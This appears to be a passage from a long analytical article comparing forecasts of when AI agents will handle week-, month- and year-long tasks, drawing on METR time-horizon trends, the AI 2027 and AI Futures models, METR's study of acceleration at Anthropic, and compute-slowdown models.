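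*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated AI research, uses the 131-day trend on the grounds that the years since 2023 better cover the period in which people have applied frontier AI to research. This is a good reason for a study of AI research, but it is not evidence that the rate will last. The 131-day trend suits forecasters who expect the conditions of the past three years to continue, while those who think those years were unusual have more reason to use the 196-day trend.

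All three trends assume that growth will not level off. METR did not fit an S-shaped growth curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR therefore does not estimate a ceiling, but there could still be one.

### The University of Utah projection

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) used METR's newer data to study when organisations might build their own software instead of buying it. Like METR, they fitted straight lines to the logarithms of frontier models' horizons, one starting in 2023 and the other in 2019. On the line from 2023, the 50% horizon doubles every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days.

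The analysis followed METR's rule and left out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, because measurements become unreliable beyond that point. This excluded the model with the highest estimate in the data, 17.4 hours. That model was released in April 2026 and is presumably Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Leaving this model out probably makes the projected dates slightly late. Extended back from its one-week date, the line predicts a horizon of only about 10 hours for April 2026, so including a model at 17.4 hours would have pulled it up. The rule also drops models that score above 16 hours by luck but keeps models that score too low. A statistical method that records any model scoring above 16 hours as "at least 16 hours" would have kept the information without using the unreliable number.

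The two lines give these dates:

| Task length | Success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week | 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work month | 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work month | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work year | 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

Malo and colleagues give a range of April 2027 to February 2028 around the September 2027 date, based on the 5th and 95th percentiles from resampling the models. The range leaves out METR's uncertainty about the tasks and ends before November 2028, the date from the long-run trend. As in METR's 2025 projection, the choice between the long-run and recent trends changes the date more than the errors included in the range do.

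A projection from Claude Opus 4.6 alone, with the same doubling time, gives June 2027 for tasks that take a work month. The fitted line gives a date three months later because Claude Opus 4.6 is above the line.

Requiring 80% success delays the projected date for month-long tasks by a year on the trend since 2023, and by 21 months on the trend since 2019. The April 2026 model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, between a sixth and a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR found a similar gap in older models in its 2025 paper, so the newer models got better at long tasks without becoming much more consistent at any given length.

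The measurements stop with models from April 2026, although the paper appeared in October. Malo and colleagues also looked at how newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored on Epoch AI's general capability index and several coding benchmarks. They could not add these scores to the trend line because the scores are not in hours of human work. METR reported a new doubling time from its longer TH2 tasks in November 2026, after the paper appeared.

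### How an earlier line performed

Malo and colleagues also tested this kind of projection on past data. They fitted a line to frontier models from 2023 and 2024 only, extended it, and compared it with eight frontier models that came out later. All eight had 50% horizons above the line, with a median of 3.6 times the predicted horizon.

A factor of 3.6 is 1.85 doublings, so at 129 days per doubling, agents were about eight months ahead of the predicted schedule. The older trend probably had a longer doubling time, in which case they were even further ahead.

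All eight misses were in the same direction, but they do not show that constant-doubling projections are usually too late, because the eight results are not independent. If a single change in how companies train models raised the trend around the end of 2024, every later model would be above the old line, and the eight misses would amount to one piece of evidence. Malo and colleagues add that their selection of models, changes in the mix of tasks or the way METR measures horizons could also have affected the result.

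The newer line, with its 129-day doubling time, already includes the models that exceeded the old line, so the check is no reason to move the September 2027 date earlier. But the old straight line, fitted to two years of data, missed a change in the following year, and the newer line could also miss one if progress speeds up or slows down.

### What the Utah dates leave out

Malo and colleagues present their dates as an extrapolation of benchmark results. They do not claim that a one-month horizon will let agents build and maintain a complete product, because a product combines many tasks and has to keep working after release.

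They illustrate the difference with the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source applications modelled on products such as Photoshop and Excel. Its developers and their coding agents started the applications between 30 September and 7 October 2026. Within 12 days of public development, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code and more than 30,000 test functions. At least 61% of the recorded code changes credited an AI tool. This is far more code than one person could write in a year, but in their roadmaps the developers label every application alpha or pre-alpha and rate the median one 50% ready for real work. An agent that produces a year's worth of code has not completed a one-year task if the product doesn't work properly.

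The paper also proposes a test of whether longer horizons change what customers buy. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 18.6% of respondents who built software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. Malo and colleagues suggest repeating the question by 2028 and looking for pressure on vendors' prices and sales by 2031. They would consider the strong form of their warning wrong if agents keep improving while these measures stay flat. The horizon projections could still be right even then, since customers may pay for support and reliability as well as code.

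### Dates from AI companies and international experts

Three prominent publications from 2026 also give dates for longer tasks. Much of the large apparent gap between their dates comes from different success rates and doubling times.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of research on general-purpose AI, has the slowest projection. It starts from software tasks of about 30 minutes, which agents complete with 80% success, and assumes that this length doubles every seven months. On this trend, agents could complete projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028, and projects lasting days by the end of the decade. According to the review, most experts thought AI could not yet carry out multi-day projects independently.

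The arithmetic supports these dates. If task length starts at 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches four hours in autumn 2027, eight hours in spring 2028, a full work week in summer 2029 and about 58 hours, or seven working days, at the end of 2029.

*When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) projects much faster progress. It assumes that the length of METR's software tasks that AI can complete with 50% success doubles roughly every four months. If the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within reach in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027.

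The main text uses "reliably" for tasks that, according to a footnote, models complete with 50% reliability on METR's measure. The trend looks the same at 80%, according to the same footnote. The growth rate may be similar, but the dates at 80% are later, so a reader who takes "reliably" in its ordinary sense would expect the weeks-long tasks too soon.

Anthropic cautiously describes a trend of doubling every four months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that trend gives a horizon of one work week in September 2026, two work weeks in January 2027 and one work month in May 2027. By the end of 2027, the horizon would be more than three work months. Anthropic's examples suggest an even faster pace, from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every three months. However, calculating the rate from only two models can easily exaggerate it, and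 four months is closer to the trends that use many models.

The Safety Report's one-week date is almost three years later than the one from Anthropic's trend. If the Safety Report had used a 50% success rate instead of 80%, and the 50% horizon were five times as long as the 80% horizon, its date would be about 16 months earlier, which is nearly half the gap. The rest comes from Anthropic's shorter doubling time and newer starting model.

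Anthropic also reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's software in April 2026, work that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Four years is about 8,000 working hours, or roughly 10 hours per fix. If the fixes were mostly separate, METR would count them as hundreds of tasks of about 10 hours each rather than as one four-year task. The example therefore fits a horizon of about 12 hours. It also shows that agents can complete years' worth of work well before they can do a single year-long task.

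The third date is mid-2028. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest AI will automate months-long AI research and development projects by then. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. They stressed that they were giving their own views, not their employers', according to a Hungarian news report by Qubit, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026).

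Chan and colleagues cite TH1.1 for what AI can do today, but they specify no trend or success rate in their sentence about mid-2028. On the Utah paper's trend since 2023, agents would have a 50% horizon of four to five work months by mid-2028, but their 80% horizon would not reach one month until September 2028. On the trend since 2019, the 50% horizon would not reach one month until November 2028. The mid-2028 date therefore fits the recent trend at 50% success, or an assumption that growth will speed up. However, a 50% success rate does not fit the ordinary meaning of "automated" very well, because a company whose agents failed at half of its projects would still need people to find and redo the failures.

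The date also applies to AI research, a narrower field than software in general. Chan and colleagues expect this to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, since most of it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and takes place in companies with detailed data about their own work. But they note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An AI with an average horizon of several months could still fail much shorter tasks like these.

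The agreement between these publications is weaker evidence than it may appear. Clark co-wrote both the Anthropic article and the September paper, and both draw on METR's data for current abilities. Bengio co-wrote the September paper and was also the first-named author of the Safety Report, which seven months earlier had projected that agents would complete only days-long projects by the end of the decade. The two dates are compatible if the September paper uses the recent trend and a 50% success rate, because the Safety Report used a slower trend and a higher success rate.

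## What dates follow if growth speeds up?

In an accelerating projection, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Forecasters also call this superexponential growth. The simplest version shortens every doubling by the same percentage. If the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, then

waiting time for n doublings = d × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

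If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take d + 0.9d + 0.81d and so on, where d is the length of the first. The sum is 10d × (1 − 0.9^n). If the first doubling takes 212 days, the second takes 191 and the eighth takes 101. A work month is 7.4 doublings from a one-hour horizon in February 2025. Since 0.9^7.4 is about 0.46, those doublings take 2,120 × 0.54, or about 1,146 days, which gives a date of April 2028.

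| Each doubling shorter by | Work week | Work month | Work year | Every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (constant doubling) | March 2028 | June 2029 | July 2031 | never |
| 5% | December 2027 | October 2028 | February 2030 | October 2036 |
| 10% | August 2027 | April 2028 | February 2029 | December 2030 |
| 20% | March 2027 | mid-2027 | October 2027 | January 2028 |

A 10% speed-up brings the one-week date forward by seven months and the one-year date by almost two and a half years. The last column exists because the sum can never exceed d/0.1, which is 2,120 days here. The formula therefore gives a date no later than December 2030 for every task length.

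As Kwa and colleagues noted, an infinite horizon makes sense for an AI that matches human experts at everything. But the date when the curve reaches infinity has little practical meaning. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reasoned that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering does only ten years of it, so an AI that completes ten-year tasks with 80% success would already be superhuman.

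Growth might speed up for two reasons. First, longer tasks may need few new skills, since someone who can plan and organise a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one. Second, AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts include both effects.

### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The scenario was based on a forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task in AI research as well as a company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. Running 30 copies of it for every human research engineer would take 5% of the company's computing budget.

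*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed with 80% success. It uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is between METR's long-run trend (7 months) and its trend since 2024 (3.5 months). Eli Lifland, the group's in-house forecaster, gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, gave 40%. They put most of the remaining probability on a constant doubling time and gave a 10% chance that doublings would get longer. These probabilities exclude any speedup from AI helping with research, which the model adds separately.

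Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed much more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 work months, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought that the ability to do six months of real work might be enough, but that an AI might need a far longer horizon on METR's tasks before it could do that.

The formula shows how much this disagreement matters:

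| Required horizon at 80% success | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work months | November 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 work years | April 2031 | March 2028 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference delays the date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by less than eight months if growth speeds up. Assuming a speed-up therefore makes the least certain input matter much less, but the date then depends on a 10% figure that has little evidence behind it.

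The 10% rule also makes the forecast depend oddly on its starting point, because the first doubling always takes the full 4.5 months. If the record horizon in early 2025 had been 15 milliseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60,000 times shorter, the accelerating version would reach 1.5 work months only 13 months later than it does from 15 minutes. In an online discussion, one of the model's authors agreed that the rule was crude and in effect tied to the horizon at the time. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that some points raised by titotal, an online critic, were useful in building the next model.

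The full model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they release. Both forecasters' medians were in 2027, with 80% ranges of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic. A month later, Lifland changed the model after feedback, which moved his median to 2029. When they also considered factors outside their models, Lifland's original median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 2033. All three of these overall medians are later than the year in the scenario's title.

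### From month-long tasks to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's second forecast shows how far apart the dates for a task length and a milestone can be. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the machine learning research problems in METR's suite, and adds the time needed to gain each missing ability.

One of these is completing month-long software projects with 80% success, on fairly small codebases and with tests supplied. After that, the AI still has to handle large codebases, work without supplied tests, manage several connected projects, and become much faster and cheaper. Lifland's median estimates for these remaining steps add up to about 25 months of progress at the 2024 pace, Jurkovic's to about 17, and FutureSearch's to about 62. These totals are approximate because medians do not strictly add, and AI help with research would shorten the wait.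 Even so, all three expected a substantial gap between an AI that can do such month-long projects and one that can replace a company's engineers.

The authors later found that their code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up progress along the way. In their example, progress at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error shifted the model's median by about nine months.

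### Why does one seven-month schedule reach a week only in 2030?

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains the horizon model to general readers. Before adding any speed-up, it estimates that METR's seven-month doubling time would give day-long horizons in 2028, week-long ones in 2030 and year-long ones around 2035. The calculation from a one-hour horizon in February 2025 uses almost the same doubling time but gives a work-week horizon in March 2028.

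About half of the gap comes from the success rate. The post's chart shows tasks that AI completes with 80% success, so the schedule starts from 15 minutes instead of an hour, which adds two doublings, or 14 months.

The choice between work time and calendar time probably explains the other half. Starting from 15 minutes, the trend reaches a 40-hour work week in May 2029, which is too early to match the post, and a 168-hour calendar week in August 2030. The post's 2035 date for year-long tasks is harder to explain, because the trend reaches a work year in September 2032 and a calendar year of 8,760 hours at the end of 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic give a slightly slower doubling time of 7.5 months for 80% success, which would move the calendar year to August 2034 but also push the calendar week to January 2031. The post's dates are probably loosely rounded, so 2035 should not count as a separate,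 more pessimistic forecast.

The post then argues that growth should speed up. People complete long projects by breaking them into stages, remembering what they have done and learning as they go. Once an AI has these abilities, going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, although both are increases of about 100,000-fold.

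This argument is plausible for people, but current AI may not work the same way. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves noted that AI had relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning to solve tasks. If an AI succeeds because it has seen many similar problems, a six-month project might be much harder for it than a one-month one, since fewer examples of six-month projects exist.

### How the forecasts moved in late 2025 and 2026

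In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the new model's representative date as May 2031.

The new milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Unlike the superhuman coder, it does not have to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer. In the new model, the horizon grows with "effective compute", which combines computing power with software improvements. The projected date still depended heavily on acceleration. When one user of the online version made every doubling of the horizon equally hard, the automated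 coder was not projected to arrive until 2042.

About three months later, in April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. It used METR's revised task suite and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland cut his doubling-time estimate from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

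Kokotajlo assumes that growth will speed up a good deal, as a rough calculation shows. A model released in April 2026 had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a work year in May 2029, 37 months after the release. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, it will get there in May 2028, close to his median. The group's own model is more complicated.

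Cutting the required horizon from three years to one probably mattered less than shortening the doubling time. The lower horizon removes 1.6 doublings, which would take over six months if the doubling time stays constant but only a little over two months with the 10% speed-up. The shorter doubling time cuts the whole wait by more than a quarter.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. It explained that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does (AI Futures Project, 2026). People also disagreed so strongly about acceleration that their dates could differ vastly. The group now gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

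An uplift of 1 means AI gives no benefit, so the simple version of the method tracks uplift minus one and assumes this difference doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The difference must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

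This method avoids the argument about accelerating horizons, but nobody knows the current uplift well either. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average uplift of 4, which would put the automated coder in September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, taken from a METR experiment, was 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030. These dates are more than two and a half years apart, even with the same assumed growth rate.

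The forecasts from uplift, horizons and company revenue gave nearly the same date, which Kokotajlo found striking. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked values that fitted their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent. Their dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

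### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

The group also checks its dates by comparing the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions with actual events. It estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates to match. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the February 2026 assessment found events moving at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. In April, the group wrote that about 65% of the predicted pace would lead to an automated coder in 2028.

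In August, they estimated 70% to 90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Some of the increase may come from the authors dropping old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the test. The grade also depends on which measures they include. AI's speed-up of research was well behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

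Three months later, they thought the same measure was ahead of the scenario. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports and quotes the group's November 2026 update. All its authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that can take over AI research as well as coding, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

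The largest reason was a study that METR had just published about Anthropic. Lifland wrote that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Zvi also expects rapid progress, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

The November dates are for a milestone, not projections of when the horizon will reach a given length. So they aren't evidence that agents will have a one-year horizon in 2027, although a superhuman AI researcher could presumably do very long research tasks.

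### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any increase was due to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR published its findings on 5 November. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

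The main evidence in the public report is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

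METR also studied data on computing power, training methods and code, and interviewed about 15 staff. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

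Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to the study, as quoted by Zvi, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

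*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, lists the main reasons METR's estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

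The slow baseline is a particular problem for horizon projections because they follow the best model from any company. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with competitors. A company that starts behind can improve twice as fast as before without the best available AI improving any faster.

### What twice the pace would do to the dates

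Epoch's index gives a rough way to convert the result of METR's study into time horizons, which the study did not measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the number of points per doubling stays constant, the doubling time halves when index scores rise twice as fast.

Claude Opus 4.5, with its 320-minute horizon, was five doublings short of a work month in November 2025. At the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023, those doublings would take 21 months. They would take 16 months if progress is 1.3 times as fast, 11 if it is twice as fast, and 7 if it is three times as fast. Because METR is uncertain about the acceleration, the projected date for month-long tasks varies by about nine months.

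The result also fits the speed-up in the *AI 2027* model surprisingly well. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the pace doubles after 6.6 doublings, or about 22 months. October 2026 is about 22 months after the midpoint of METR's baseline period, which falls around the start of 2025.

But this match does not confirm the 10% rule. The rule describes how the horizon would grow without AI help in research, on the reasoning that longer tasks might need few new skills. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI help. A forecaster who uses the study as evidence for the rule and then adds AI's effect on research would count the same acceleration twice.

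### Will growth keep speeding up?

Comparing two periods also cannot show whether growth is still speeding up or sped up only once. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three. For those three, two straight lines fit best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating also fit individual measures well. If growth sped up only once, when companies introduced reasoning models, the right method is a constant-doubling projection at the recent rate.

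AI can keep shortening the doubling time only if each generation speeds up research by more than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose the next improvement takes 20% more work than the last. If the latest AI makes research 10% faster, the improvement takes 9% longer, and growth slows. If the AI makes research 33% faster, the improvement takes 10% less time, as in the formula. AI can therefore be very useful to researchers without speeding them up enough to sustain acceleration.

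Whether the feedback is strong enough was an open question in 2026. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper on it in the METR note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to Zvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted researchers and did not yet drive research by itself. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves other inputs, such as staff or computing power for experiments. If those inputs explain the speed-up, it will last only as long as companies can keep increasing them faster than before.

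Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by mid-2026. The calculation starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. It assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is a weak point because code written by AI may well be longer than it needs to be. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Progress also may not speed up as much as output per researcher if experiments have to wait for computing power.

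METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas for training methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more by itself. But METR changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during its study and was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis, the evidence outsiders would most need to judge whether acceleration will continue.

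Growth may also have sped up more on some kinds of tasks than on others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that software tasks with easily checked results are already in the superexponential range, based partly on some very large ones that AI had completed with fairly simple supporting software. An agent that can test its work at every step can correct its errors, so a longer task need not be much harder. Naam objects that the *AI 2027* horizons are far above those in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Both can be right if growth has sped up only on work that a computer can check.

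Continued acceleration makes little difference to the projected dates for month-long tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for the next five doublings is 18% shorter than at a constant pace, while a single lasting increase to twice the pace halves it. Compounding matters more for longer tasks. Over the 11 doublings from one hour to a work year, the same acceleration shortens the wait by 38%.

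## Which forecasts expect slower growth?

Some forecasters expect growth in time horizons to slow because computing power is expensive. AI companies have used rapidly growing amounts of it to train models, run experiments and let agents work longer on each task, and at some point they will no longer be able to afford such increases. The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on when it starts. If the trend since 2023 continues, agents will reach month-long tasks in 2027, so a slowdown that began in 2028 would delay only longer tasks and more reliable work.

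### A model that ties horizons to computing power

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most detailed forecast of slower growth. It projects that if OpenAI's computing power grows as the company projected, agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

The model first assumes that a time horizon depends on two things multiplied together: the computing power used to train a model, and the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. This gives

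horizon growth = ε × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so with the same algorithms, a model trained with ten times the compute would have a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The second step explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which also take computing power, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

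growth in algorithmic efficiency ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the compute spent on experiments, and A is the algorithmic efficiency reached so far. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If A grows faster than that, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows.

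Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that companies split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Both parts then grow at the same rate, and the two steps combine into

horizon growth = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the ratio between their growth rates was also roughly constant. If that ratio stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, and the horizon takes twice as long to double. Compute has such a large effect in this model because it drives both training and the search for better algorithms.

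### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The forecast depends on ε staying the same as models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so comparing them shows the effect of compute when the algorithms don't change. If ε is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line.

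The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores. This produced 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation.

The lines flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which is too little to get the most out of the largest. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained an equally good model. The shared slope then explained 95% of the variation.

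This is decent evidence for one part of the model, but it comes from only two families of AI models, and neither consists of reasoning models, which account for much of the recent growth. The test also doesn't cover the second step, in which better algorithms depend only on compute. Whitfill and colleagues used the slope to estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year. Their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the data fit very different accounts of how much progress came from algorithms.

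### From OpenAI's budget to 2033

To turn the model into dates, Whitfill and colleagues needed one company's past and future compute, and they chose OpenAI because the most data was available for it. They took its past spending from tax filings and estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, then converted dollars into computing operations by guessing which chips OpenAI had used and at what prices. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate.

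On this path, compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast therefore includes high spending in 2026, so such spending cannot show whether the slowdown will come.

If growth continues at its old rate until the start of 2028, agents would then be a year and a half away from one-month tasks on the old trend, reaching them in mid-2029. If they reach them in mid-2033 instead, the same doublings would take five and a half years. By this rough calculation, growth after the start of 2028 would be about a quarter of its old rate, with a doubling roughly every two years instead of every seven months.

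The delay is longer when agents must succeed more often. Compared with the simple trend, one-month tasks are projected to arrive four years later at 50% success and seven years later at 80%. The 80% horizon reaches each task length later than the 50% horizon, so more of its remaining growth falls in the slow period. Growth that would take 14 to 18 months at the old pace takes four to five years at the new one.

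The delays could be even longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues let the returns to compute decline, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had already reached about a work week by November 2026, so the projected delay for one-week tasks did not happen.

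The forecast that gives the 2033 date also starts from the seven-month trend. The table shows how the University of Utah projection's dates change if growth falls to a quarter of its rate at the beginning of 2028. The projection reaches one-month tasks at 50% success before that slowdown starts.

| Task length and success rate | Trend since 2023 continues | Growth falls to a quarter in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
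| Work month, 50% | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| Work month, 80% | September 2028 | late 2030 |
| Work year, 50% | December 2028 | late 2031 |
| Work year, 80% | January 2030 | early 2036 |

The argument for a slowdown can be right even if the 2033 date is wrong. It now matters most for year-long tasks and for people who need agents to succeed more than half the time.

Using one company's budget is also a problem because slower growth at OpenAI would delay the record only if its competitors slowed down too. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario "primarily illustrative" and provide a web app where users can enter a different spending path.

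### What if AI speeds up its own development?

The model assumes that only computing power limits the search for better algorithms, so more researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates even without more computing power.

Whitfill and colleagues checked how much this matters by adding human staff to the model. They used an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI, where staff numbers had been growing 1.6-fold a year. With staff included, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% without them.

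The change is small because staff numbers grow slowly, but AI labour might grow faster. If AI assistance made the effective research workforce grow fourfold a year, and compute was growing three- or fourfold a year before the slowdown, the same formula gives a fall in horizon growth of about a third when compute growth halves. If workforce growth instead rose from 1.6-fold to fourfold a year just as compute slowed, the extra labour would offset much of the loss, and horizon growth would end up only 8% to 15% below its earlier rate. The case for a long delay therefore depends on AI adding little to research, or on experiments being the bottleneck.

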